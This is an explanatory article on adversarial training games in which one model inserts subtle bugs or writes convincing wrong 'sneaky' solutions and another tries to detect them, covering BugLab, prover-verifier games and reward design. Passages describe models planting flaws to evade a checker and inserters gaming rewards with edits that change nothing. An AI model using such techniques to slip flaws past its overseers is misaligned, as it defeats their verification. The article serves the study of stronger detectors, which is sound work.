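# Adversarial games between models that insert bugs and models that find them

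## What is a game between a bug inserter and a bug finder, and why train one?

A bug-insertion game trains two machine-learning models against each other so that one of them gets good at finding mistakes. The *inserter* takes a piece of correct work and puts a flaw into it. The *detector* reads the result and reports whether it contains a flaw and, in most versions, where. The detector earns a reward for finding the flaw, and the inserter earns one if the detector misses it. The work is usually computer code, but it can be a solution to a mathematics problem, which can also go wrong at a single step. Researchers have no standard names for the two models. They also call the inserter a selector, an injector, a tamperer, a sneaky prover or Red, and the detector a critic, a verifier or Blue.

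People train these games because good examples of bugs are scarce. Public code is plentiful, but Microsoft Research's *Finding and fixing bugs with deep learning* points out that only a few small datasets mark where the bugs are. The usual way to get more examples is to search a project's history for bug fixes and treat the code before each fix as buggy. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) did this for open-source Python projects and found about 1,300 accidental uses of the wrong variable, a common mistake. Inserting the same kind of mistake into correct functions produced more than 147,000 examples.

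Many of the labels in security data are also wrong. When a change fixes a vulnerability, dataset builders may label every function it touched as vulnerable, including functions the programmer was only tidying up. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, that label accuracy in widely used collections falls below 60%. *VulValidate* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found between 20% and 71% of labels inaccurate in the real-world datasets it covered. Firmer evidence takes a lot of work to produce. Nong and colleagues describe one benchmark whose builders worked through roughly 2,500 sources and 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and ended up with 23 working exploits.

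An inserted flaw avoids all this, because whoever inserted it knows which line changed and what it said before. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg described a system that would plant random errors in a program, keep a hidden record of them, and use the share that the programmer found to estimate what share of the unknown errors he was finding. The estimate depends on planted errors being about as easy to find as accidental ones.

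### One round of play

Take a short function, presumed correct:

```python
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    """A customer may empty the account but not overdraw it."""
    return amount <= balance
```

The inserter changes `<=` to `<`. The function behaves as before for nearly every input, but it now refuses a customer who has 50 and asks for 50.

A *validity check* then tests, independently of the detector's judgement, whether the edit made the work wrong. Here it can simply run both versions on a range of inputs until their outputs differ. On a balance of 50 and an amount of 50, the original returns true and the edited version returns false, so the flaw counts. In arithmetic problems the check might compare the final answer with a known one. In the security game in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the inserter gets no reward unless its code builds, passes the tests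 and does the required task, and unless a real exploit works against it in an isolated container.

The detector then receives the edited function without the original. It can answer "no bug", or "bug here" and point to a place. The description under the function's name reveals the bug. Without it, `<` might be a cautious bank's intended rule. Code rarely comes with a formal statement of what it should do, so a detector has to rely on names, comments and usual practice. The detector gets the reward if it points to the comparison, but if it answers "no bug", the inserter gets the reward for what is called an *evasion*.

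Training then updates both models' weights, and the game repeats for many thousands of rounds. In this process, called *co-training*, the two models learn in turn or together, each against recent versions of the other. The hope is that once the detector has learned to check comparisons closely, the inserter no longer earns a reward for putting bugs there and has to switch to bugs the detector has not yet learned to find.

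Without the validity check, the inserter's easiest way to win would be to make edits that don't change what the code does. For example, Python's `find` method returns −1 when it doesn't find the text and never returns anything lower, so testing for `<= -1` is equivalent to testing for `== -1`. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) reports this swap in BugLab, an early bug-insertion game that counted the inserter's edits as bugs whether or not they changed behaviour. The trained detector went on to "repair" correct code. Such an edit is a *degenerate flaw*, one that earns the inserter reward without teaching the detector anything useful.

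Running two programs can show that they differ, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. A validity check that relies on tests will therefore reject any real flaw that its tests don't trigger, which may include some of the subtlest flaws.

### Why some of the code must be clean

If every function in the game contained a bug, a detector that always answered "bug" would always be right, and training would not change that answer. Asking for the location as well makes the task harder, but there is still no penalty for guessing.

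Designers mix in clean samples, and a detector that reports a flaw in one of them raises a *false alarm* and loses reward. BugLab always includes the unmodified version of each function. Pahwa and colleagues score their detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed samples it flags and the share of clean samples it passes. A detector that always answers "bug" scores 100% on the flawed samples and 0% on the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, however many samples are clean.

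Another, less obvious leak occurs when all the flawed samples have passed through the inserter and none of the clean ones have. The detector can then learn to recognise the inserter's style and ignore the bugs. Pahwa and colleagues prevent this by having the inserter also produce the clean samples, making a harmless edit of about the same size to each.

The proportion of clean code matters even more outside the game. He and colleagues cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. If a detector catches 90% of bugs and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean functions, about 95% of its warnings are right when half the functions are buggy. With one buggy function for every 2,000 clean ones, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms for each bug in the code, and fewer than 1% of its warnings are right.

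### Random edits and planted bugs

Training an inserter is the most elaborate way to get bugs into correct code. The easiest is to make random edits, which software engineers have done for decades. This is called *mutation testing*, and Richard Lipton proposed it as a student in 1971. A tool applies fixed rules (swap an operator, delete a statement) to produce many slightly altered programs, called mutants, and runs the project's tests on each. A mutant that fails a test is "killed". One that survives either reveals a gap in the tests or isn't a bug. The purpose is to grade the tests, but the same rules can also generate training data for a detector.

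Mutant quality is a problem because many mutants are so crude that any test kills them, and others, called *equivalent mutants*, behave exactly like the original. Nobody seems sure how many mutants are equivalent. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates of 5% to 20%; *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives a range of 4% to 39%; and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as usually negligible.

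Kiele and colleagues also ran an experiment that amounts to half of a bug-insertion game. They gave language models a small programming problem, its correct solution and a handful of tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. The visible tests served as the detector. To count as valid, a bug had to pass all of them and fail at least one test in a much larger hidden set. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, 87.7% of the bugs met both conditions, compared with 12.2% when the models could not see the tests and 4.4% for a rule-based mutation tool. The models were not trained during the experiment, so the whole gain came from showing them the tests.

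People can also insert bugs. To train OpenAI's bug-finding model CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and check that an existing critic missed them. A person can judge which bugs matter, but each bug takes time and money. A learned inserter could produce bugs nearly as cheaply as random insertion and keep adapting them to the detector's weaknesses, but it would favour bugs that matter only to the extent that its reward and validity check select for them.

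### How the game differs from a generative adversarial network

The best-known relative of the game is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method for producing realistic images and other data. A generator makes samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likens the two to a counterfeiter and the police. If the generator produces a sample *x* with probability *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*) and the real data contain it with probability *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*), the discriminator's best estimate that *x* is real is

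*D*(*x*) = *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*)).

In the ideal outcome the generator matches the real data exactly, and *D*(*x*) is ½ everywhere. The police can only guess.

The bug game is a contest like the one in a GAN, but the inserter is trained differently. A GAN's generator learns by following a gradient. The discriminator's score changes smoothly with every pixel, so the gradient shows which small changes would make the picture more convincing. Code has no such gradient because it changes in discrete steps, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, with nothing in between. Inserters therefore learn either by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished attempt, or, as in BugLab, by imitating the edits on which the detector did worst.

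GAN users mostly want the generator, whereas in the bug game the detector is normally the model put to use. Allamanis and colleagues, for example, discard their inserter after training. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which involves sneaky provers, is a partial exception because it also aimed to produce a model whose correct solutions are easy to check.

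A larger difference is what the inserter has to imitate. A GAN compares its fakes with real examples, which pushes the fakes towards realism. The usual bug game compares flawed code with correct code and includes no natural bugs. The inserter has to write flaws that look like correct code but that the validity check confirms are wrong. Neither requirement pushes the flaws towards the mistakes that programmers make. Because the flaws must be wrong, the game also need not end with the detector guessing. If the code and its context determine what is correct, a good enough detector could in principle be right every time.

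*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a method for pre-training language models, is in some ways more similar to a bug game. It trains a larger model to spot words that a small model has replaced with plausible alternatives, then discards the small model. If the small model happens to restore the original word, the word counts as genuine, which is a simple validity check. The small model normally learns only to predict missing words. When Clark and colleagues trained it to fool the larger model instead, the results got worse. The small model predicted the missing word correctly 58% of the time instead of 65%, and it put most of its probability on a single word, so its replacements had little variety. This 2020 experiment used small models and replaced words instead of inserting bugs, so it doesn't prove much about current systems, but it does suggest that training against an adversarial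 opponent is not necessarily better than training against one with no adversarial objective.

### Three claims about what the game achieves

Reports of success with these games tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the inserted bugs got harder to find, that they resemble natural bugs, and that the detector got better at finding natural bugs.

Scores from inside the game cannot show that the flaws got harder to find. Pahwa and colleagues note that their detector's training reward keeps rising when the inserter has stopped improving, and a rise in evasions could equally mean that the detector has got worse. The cleaner test is to give early and late flaws to the same *frozen opponent*, a detector whose weights no longer change. This only shows whether the flaws got harder for that opponent. In the experiment by Kiele and colleagues, bugs written with the tests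 visible got past those tests far more often than the other bugs did, but they failed about the same share of the hidden tests, so by that measure they were no subtler.

A bug that is hard to find also doesn't necessarily resemble a natural mistake. Suppose the inserter had made `can_withdraw` refuse a withdrawal of exactly 7,919. Hardly any test would catch this bug, and no programmer would write it by accident. Kiele and colleagues evidently anticipated such bugs, because their prompt forbids arbitrary "magic numbers". To show that inserted bugs resemble natural ones, we have to compare them with real bugs. The Ochiai coefficient is one measure of how much the tests that fail because of an inserted bug overlap with the tests that fail because of a real one.

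Anyone who wants to use the detector mainly needs to know whether it got better at finding natural mistakes, and good results on inserted bugs are weak evidence of that. He et al. trained a classifier on randomly inserted wrong-variable bugs and found it nearly perfect on new bugs inserted the same way. On real bugs from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs that it caught) fell by 56%. Once they added clean code in realistic quantities, only 3% of its warnings were right. A detector trained alongside a bug inserter has to pass the same kind of test on real code. It also has to beat a detector trained on just as many random bugs to show that the adversary contributed anything.

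A detector can pass that test even if the inserted flaws look nothing like natural ones. He and colleagues got their best results by training first on large numbers of unrealistic random bugs and then on a few hundred real ones. Leaving out either stage made the detector worse.

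## What should each player be paid for, and where does the game settle?

A bug-insertion game should reward the inserter only for a flaw that is valid and that the detector misses. Let *V* be 1 if the edit passes the validity check and 0 if it fails, and let *c* be the probability that the detector reports a bug. On average the inserter then earns

*R* = *V* × (1 − *c*).

The detector earns a reward for each flaw it catches and loses some for each false alarm.

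Suppose a detector catches 70% of real bugs and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean functions. If the reward were just 1 − *c*, an inserter that planted real bugs would earn 0.30 on average. An inserter that just renamed a variable would earn 0.95, because the function would still work and the detector passes 95% of working functions. With a better detector that catches 90% of bugs and raises false alarms on 1% of clean functions, the gap widens to 0.10 versus 0.99. The inserter would therefore do best by making edits that leave the function working. Multiplying by *V* reduces the reward for those edits to zero.

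Adding the two parts is riskier than multiplying them. Suppose validity counted for 20% of the reward and evasion for 80%. Against the original detector, the renamed variable would earn 0.76 and the real bug only 0.44. Pahwa and colleagues give their inserter no reward for an invalid flaw, and they found that a hand-weighted mixture did no better. The validity score can itself be a product of several checks. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a bug counts only if the original project runs and passes its target tests, the edit applies and stays within set limits, and the target tests then fail.

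If the detector catches every real bug, the product still gives the inserter no reason to keep writing valid bugs, because a valid bug and a meaningless edit both earn zero. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), where the second player repairs bugs, avoids this by giving the inserter −1 for invalid bugs. Like *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), it also withholds the reward for bugs that the other player can never solve.

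### When the worst case is not the usual case

Even with the right rewards, the game can settle on a detector that is poor at finding natural bugs. Suppose there are two types of valid bug, A and B, and the detector can concentrate on only one of them. It catches these shares:

| Detector concentrates on | Type A caught | Type B caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 50% |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Type B is harder to catch whichever row the detector chooses, so the inserter always plants B. The detector's best reply is to concentrate on B, and it catches 50%. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*.

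Now suppose that 90% of natural bugs are type A. The detector from the game catches 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of natural bugs. A detector that concentrated on A would catch 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. Even though both players have played perfectly, the detector from the game misses 24 more natural bugs in every hundred than the one that concentrated on A. The detector from the game is better only if more than half of natural bugs are type B.

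The game's detector is guaranteed to catch at least half of the bugs whatever the mixture, while the detector that concentrates on A would catch only 20% if somebody deliberately planted type B. That guarantee may be useful in security work, where an attacker chooses the flaw. For accidental mistakes, the mixture that programmers produce matters more. Adding natural bugs to the training data can make concentrating on A the better strategy, but in this example they would have to make up more than five-ninths of all the bugs.

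The conflict arises because the detector has to choose. A detector with enough capacity to learn both types well would face no such trade-off.

### Why old opponents stay in the mix

The two-bug game settles because type B is the inserter's best choice whatever the detector does. Other games, such as matching pennies, have no such choice. Two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In the bug version, the two types are equally difficult, and the detector catches a bug only if it is concentrating on that type.

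Suppose the inserter is planting A. Training turns the detector towards A, and it catches every bug. Training then turns the inserter towards B, and every bug gets through. The detector follows to B, the inserter returns to A, and both are back where they started. Each new version has beaten its latest opponent, but neither player has improved. At the only equilibrium, both players choose between A and B at random with equal odds, and the detector catches half the bugs.

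According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), training against the latest opponent works in general if beating that opponent implies beating all the earlier ones, which is not the case in games such as rock-paper-scissors. The usual remedy is to keep earlier opponents in the training mix, so that a detector that forgets type A loses reward. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

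The prover-verifier experiments do something similar. Kirchner and colleagues restart the detector from the same initial weights in every round and train it on solutions from the initial prover and all previous rounds. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also keeps the data from every round but gives each round twice the weight of the one before, so the newest always supplies slightly more than half the data.

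Training against old opponents helps prevent forgetting, but it doesn't make the bugs more natural. In the two-bug game, every past inserter that had learned its best move would also have planted type B.

### Who should commit first?

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) works out which versions of a closely related game settle well. In that game, a *prover* sees a yes-or-no question and sends a message, and the detector reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The prover always argues for yes. The two players' goals align when yes is the right answer, but when it isn't, the prover is trying to get the detector to accept a false proof, which corresponds to an inserted flaw.

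Each player tries to minimise a loss, which is −log *p*(correct answer) for the detector and −log *p*(yes) for the prover, where *p* is the probability that the detector assigns. The logarithm penalises confident errors heavily, because the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Anil and colleagues want the detector to have two properties from the mathematics of proofs. It is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

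Whether the game leads there depends on the order of play. The players' moves here are whole strategies, in practice the weights of their networks, and a player can choose its strategy before or after seeing the particular question. When one player commits first and allows for the other's best reply, the stable outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. When they choose at the same time, it is a Nash equilibrium. That gives eight possible orders:

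| Order of play | Does an equilibrium give a complete and sound detector? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector commits first and the question comes later (two orders) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit together, then the question comes | Not necessarily | The detector ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the detector, then the question comes | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
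| The question comes before the detector commits (four orders) | No | The detector needs no proof |

The last row fails because a detector built for one known question can output the right answer without learning anything about checking proofs.

When the prover commits first, the game fails because the prover does best by being uninformative. Suppose the answer is yes half the time. If the prover sends different messages for yes and no, the detector learns to tell them apart, and the prover's loss becomes infinite on the questions where the answer is no. If the prover always sends the same message, the detector can only guess, and the prover's loss is only −log ½ on every question. This result depends on the logarithm. A prover rewarded for its average acceptance rate would get 50% with either strategy and have no reason to prefer one.

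When both players choose their strategies simultaneously, a complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. For example, the detector may ignore all messages while the prover sends gibberish, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

If the detector commits to a strategy first, it can do better by switching from an incomplete or unsound strategy to a complete and sound one. The prover will then respond with valid proofs, and the detector will avoid the errors it would otherwise make. This assumes that a complete and sound strategy is available to the detector.

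### Two toy experiments

Anil and colleagues tested the game on two small problems. In one, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and argues that it is a 1. It can send any of 16 symbols, but it cannot send "1" when it has seen a 0, so sending "1" proves that it saw a 1.

Gradient descent provably leads to the right outcome in this game if the detector learns much faster than the prover and each player treats the other's current strategy as fixed. The prover learns to send "1" whenever it sees a 1, and the detector learns to accept only "1". If the prover's updates account for how the detector will adapt, the direction of learning reverses and the prover ends up sending uninformative symbols.

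The other problem uses a 10-by-10 image containing a small red or blue plus sign. The detector can look at only part of the image, and the prover, which argues that the plus is blue, sends it a location to look at. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the detector rejected it.

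High accuracy during training would not have shown that the detector was checking proofs, since it could have been relying on some quirk of the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the detector and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. For comparison they attacked a detector trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. Both detectors still accepted every true claim. The co-trained detector scored at least 0.99 on rejecting false claims in both tasks, and the other scored 0. (The paper's tables label this score precision, but a detector that accepts true claims cannot have a precision of zero. The captions also call it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which makes sense.)

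The image results come from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, and the detector's performance fluctuated throughout training. They show that the game can produce a robust detector, but give little evidence of how reliably it does so. Anil and colleagues also searched for Nash equilibria in these experiments because Stackelberg equilibria often take too much computation to find.

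### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to mathematics problems with many possible answers. One model plays both a *helpful prover*, which earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the detector, and a *sneaky prover*, which earns one for incorrect solutions that do. The detector gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Their definitions are stricter than those of Anil and colleagues:

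- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the detector gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: the detector gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind can produce.

In the language of bug games, completeness rules out false alarms on the helpful prover's work and soundness rules out evasions.

Let *v* be the detector's score, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) has to meet two conditions:

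*r*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, 1) > *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, 0) for any scores *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>;

*r*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, 1) > *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, 1) whenever *v*<sub>1</sub> > *v*<sub>2</sub>.

A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one earns more. Here *q* serves as the validity check, so a sneaky prover gains nothing from a correct solution, however convincing. The simple product *V* × (1 − *c*) narrowly fails these conditions because a valid bug that the detector is certain to catch earns no more than an invalid one, but adding a penalty for invalid edits fixes this.

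The detector's reward is its negative classification error, with helpful and sneaky solutions weighted equally. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with these rewards, a detector and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they and some sneaky prover form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the detector leads (Theorem 1). The theorem assumes that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

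The proof runs in both directions. In one direction, it starts with a complete and sound pair and a sneaky prover that gives any incorrect solution to each problem. The detector makes no errors, so it cannot improve, and the helpful prover already earns the maximum. The sneaky prover's solutions all score 0, but any other incorrect solution would also score 0, and a correct one would earn less because the sneaky prover's role is to give incorrect ones. No player gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

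Now suppose the game is at an equilibrium. The detector chooses first and could have chosen a perfect classifier, which makes no errors whatever the provers do, so it must make no errors either. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. Its solutions are therefore all correct, and the error-free detector gives them all a score of 1, which establishes completeness.

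To prove soundness, suppose the detector would give some incorrect solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, because its current one is either incorrect with a score of 0 or correct, which doesn't fit its role. So at an equilibrium, no incorrect solution can score above 0.

### What fails for real networks

The proof assumes a perfect classifier, as Kim and Lee state in their version of it. This is a strong assumption because correctness here means matching a known final answer, so a perfect classifier could solve any problem by trying one answer after another. The proof would also work with the weaker assumption that Anil and colleagues make, that the detector has some complete and sound strategy available. Either way, the theorem assumes that a good enough detector is possible and doesn't prove it.

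The two-bug game has no sound detector, since neither strategy catches every bug. A sound detector would reject natural mistakes as well as inserted ones, which would remove the conflict between the worst case and the usual case. If soundness can't be achieved, the theorem doesn't apply and the conflict remains.

There is some evidence that a detector can be too weak for the game. When Kirchner and colleagues used a detector with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. They suspect that such a small model may be unable to check solutions, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

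Allowing the prover to be any mapping is also unrealistic. In the proof, the sneaky prover can change its solution to one problem without affecting the others, and it always finds a wrong solution that would fool the detector if one exists. In a neural network, a change to the weights usually affects many answers. The helpful and sneaky provers also share their weights, which Kirchner and colleagues think may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Training explores only some of the possible flaws, so the detector may be robust only to those the prover found.

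Training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues train the two players alternately and hope for an approximate, local version of it. The reward that worked best in practice also departs from their own conditions, because it gives every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, whether or not the solution fits the role.

### Later theory

Kim and Lee object to the strict definition of completeness because a model may get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable solutions to others. They require only that the detector accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. In their game, a fixed model solves the problem and a *translator* rewrites its solution to make it easier to check. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that the detector-led equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's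 answers and the detector is complete and sound.

On grade-school math problems, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original solver and 22.3% for a prover trained with a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee note that this prover may have scored low partly because it had no separate reasoning step before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

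Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a deeper problem in the earlier theory, which is that Anil and colleagues require the detector never to accept a false claim. The theory of interactive proofs in computer science normally allows occasional errors, because that lets a weak checker handle many more kinds of problem. A detector that accepts every true claim and accepts any false one with probability 5/8 is useful, because if it checks ten times with fresh randomness and accepts only when all ten checks pass, it accepts a false claim less than 1% of the time.

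Once Hammond and Adam-Day allow such errors, good detectors and equilibria no longer correspond. In their counterexample, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 3, and a claim is true if the number is odd. A detector with the error rates just described exists, but it does not form an equilibrium with an honest prover, because the prover can earn more by fooling the detector more often. The game can also settle on a bad detector. If the number 3 is common enough, a detector can keep its average loss low by accepting almost everything, even though it is then usually wrong about 0 and 2.

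They solve this by judging the players on the worst case instead of the average. The detector's loss becomes its error rate on the hardest true claim plus its error rate on the hardest false one. The two players may also exchange several messages. With these losses, if the problem has any valid proof systems, they are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the detector leads. As in the two-bug example, the detector may then be worse on common flaws.

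This version is hard to train. A finite set of examples may not include the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding another adversary to search for it. Computing the detector's best first move is also difficult, because the exact update has to account for how the prover will respond. That requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a large network. An approximation takes less computation but may not converge.

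They also tried several of these games on real code. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two human-written solutions to each programming problem, and the bug counted only if the program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the detector. After eight rounds of training, the detector in every version of the game did better than one trained alone, by about 11% in the best version. Some of that gap may reflect how the lone detector was trained, because its accuracy rose considerably when Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced its guesses with the correct answers during training. The experiment also left out half of a bug-insertion game, since the bugs were fixed in advance and the model that wrote them never learned from the detector's mistakes.

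## Does a learned bug inserter train a better detector than random bugs do?

In 2021, Allamanis and colleagues built BugLab, which trains the bug inserter on the detector's mistakes, and compared it with an otherwise similar system that inserts bugs at random. On natural bugs in Python code, the detector trained with the learned inserter did about three percentage points better, but it also raised more false alarms.

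### Four kinds of bug

BugLab's inserter doesn't write code. Fixed rules list the possible edits to a function, and the inserter chooses one. The rules cover four kinds of mistake:

- **Variable misuse:** one variable replaces another that is available at the same point.
- **Argument swapping:** two arguments in a function call change places.
- **Wrong operator:** a compatible operator replaces the original, such as `<=` for `<`, `or` for `and`, or `+=` for `=`.
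- **Wrong literal:** `True` becomes `False` or the reverse, or one of the integers from −2 to 2 becomes another.

The inserted bugs are slips of typing or copying, which people often overlook but recognise at once when someone points them out. The inserter still has many edits to choose from. In a test set that Allamanis and colleagues made from ordinary Python packages, the average function had 130 possible edits across 25 places.

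To undo the inserter's edit, the detector must also choose a place and an edit, so the two models can share one design. Each model first assigns a probability to every place, including a special "no bug" place, and then to every edit allowed there. The detector's answer is fully correct only if it finds the place and restores the original code. Allamanis and colleagues call the share of fully correct answers *joint accuracy*.

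They tried two designs, a graph neural network and a transformer. The graph neural network represents a function as a network of linked items (for example, each use of a variable is linked to the places that may have last set its value). The transformer reads the code as a sequence and receives some of the same links. The figures below are for the graph neural network unless otherwise stated.

### How the two models train

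Let *L*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *e*) be the loss of a detector with weights θ when edit *e* has changed function *s*. The loss is high when the detector gives the correct repair a low probability. Ideally, the detector would learn from the hardest edit to every function, which means choosing θ to minimise

E<sub>*s*</sub>[max<sub>*e*</sub> *L*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *e*)],

where E<sub>*s*</sub> is the average over functions. Finding the hardest edit would mean running the detector on every possible one, which takes too much computation. BugLab instead trains an inserter, with weights φ, to guess which edits will be hardest. The objective becomes

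max<sub>φ</sub> min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*s*,*e*</sub>[*L*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *e*)],

where *e* now comes from the inserter's own probabilities. Read literally, the first formula has the detector commit first, and the second has the inserter commit first. In practice neither does, because the models take turns:

1. The inserter proposes five edits to each function.
2. The detector trains on the edited versions and on the original.
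3. The updated detector's loss shows which of the five edits was hardest.
4. The inserter trains to make that edit more probable relative to the other four.

In the `can_withdraw` function from earlier, the rules allow seven edits, of which five change the comparison and two swap a variable. Suppose the inserter proposes five of them, including changing `<=` to `>`, where the detector gives the correct repair a probability of 90%, and changing `<=` to `<`, where it gives 30%. If none of the other proposals is harder to repair, the inserter learns to prefer `<`. It can't learn anything about the two edits it didn't propose, so BugLab makes 2% of the inserter's choices at random to keep it exploring.

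The full system runs these steps in parallel. Each model trains on a constantly refreshed pool of examples and drops an example after using it four times. Training the graph network took about a week and a half on one graphics processor.

### What the learned inserter added

To collect natural bugs, Allamanis and colleagues searched the histories of the packages in Python's public package index. They looked for changes that one of BugLab's rules could have made and that were the only code change in their file. They found about 9,000. One of the researchers read each change and its description and rejected those that did not look like bug fixes, which left 2,374 bugs. The test therefore covers only natural bugs of the simple kinds that BugLab can insert.

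They also made a much larger test set of random bugs from packages the detectors had not trained on. The first two columns of figures show joint accuracy on the two sets. The last column shows how often the detector answered "no bug" on the 2,374 natural examples after programmers had fixed them.

| Training | Random bugs | Natural bugs | Fixed code passed as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
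| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Learned inserter | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Learned inserter and harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

The second and third rows are the fair test of the learned inserter, because both detectors get new bugs throughout training and differ only in how those bugs are chosen. With the graph network, the learned inserter added only 0.2 points on random bugs but 3.0 on natural bugs. With the transformer, it added 3.4 points on natural bugs (from 20.6% to 24.0%). Most of the graph network's gain on natural bugs came from finding the right place more often, for 31.3% of bugs instead of 27.0%.

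The results give one score for each condition, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the training were repeated. But two different designs showed gains of about the same size, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Microsoft Research announced an improvement of up to 30% over the alternatives. This appears to compare the last row with the first, since 26.4% is about a third more than 20.0%. The learned inserter alone gives a smaller relative improvement of 14% (24.2% compared with 21.2%). The harmless rewrites in the last row rename variables, delete comments and reorder code, which should not change what the code does. These rewrites might have helped the random inserter too, but Allamanis and colleagues report no such test. With the transformer, the rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on natural bugs.

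They suggest that the learned inserter helps because it avoids easy bugs, so the detector learns deeper patterns. That would fit the scores, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Either way, testing only on random bugs would have suggested that the learned inserter wasn't worth the effort.

### The cost in false alarms

The detector trained with the learned inserter did worse, however, at recognizing fixed functions (last column of the table). It passed only 32.9% of them as clean, compared with 47.5% for the detector trained on new random bugs. The drop was larger with the transformer, from 52.5% to 28.6%, although adding the harmless rewrites raised it to 48.2%.

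The learned inserter seems to have made the detector better at distinguishing bugs from clean code, as well as more ready to report them. The gain on natural bugs might have come from the second change alone, since a detector with a lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more bugs. Plotting precision (the share of warnings that are right) against recall as the threshold varies helps separate the two effects, because the area under this curve is larger for a detector that ranks real bugs above clean code. Allamanis and colleagues report that the area rose from 0.108 to 0.160 for the graph network and from 0.117 to 0.140 for the transformer.

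The option to answer "no bug" was not the main reason the best detector missed natural bugs. Without that option, it had to name a location in every buggy function, and it found 37.6% of the natural bugs, up from 33.5%. Under the same conditions, it found 84.9% of the random bugs.

### Did the bugs get harder?

To test whether the inserter had improved, Allamanis and colleagues saved a copy of it every day, starting half a day into training. They had each copy produce 10,000 bugs and ran a frozen, fully trained detector from a separate run on all of them. The detector's joint accuracy fell from 64.2% on bugs from the earliest copy to 60.5% on bugs from the copy saved six days later. With so many bugs per copy, that drop is too large to be sampling error. They saw similar trends with other detectors.

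The bugs therefore became only modestly harder. Over the first five days, the opponent's accuracy at locating them barely changed (83.8% to 83.0%), while its accuracy at choosing the repair fell from 72.1% to 68.6%. On the sixth and last day, location accuracy fell to 78.7% and repair accuracy recovered to 72.4%.

The objective rewards the inserter for raising the detector's loss, which rises whether the detector looks in the wrong place or chooses the wrong repair. An inserter can therefore do equally well by hiding its bugs or by making bugs that are easy to spot but whose original code is hard to guess. People who want warnings mainly need a detector trained against well-hidden bugs.

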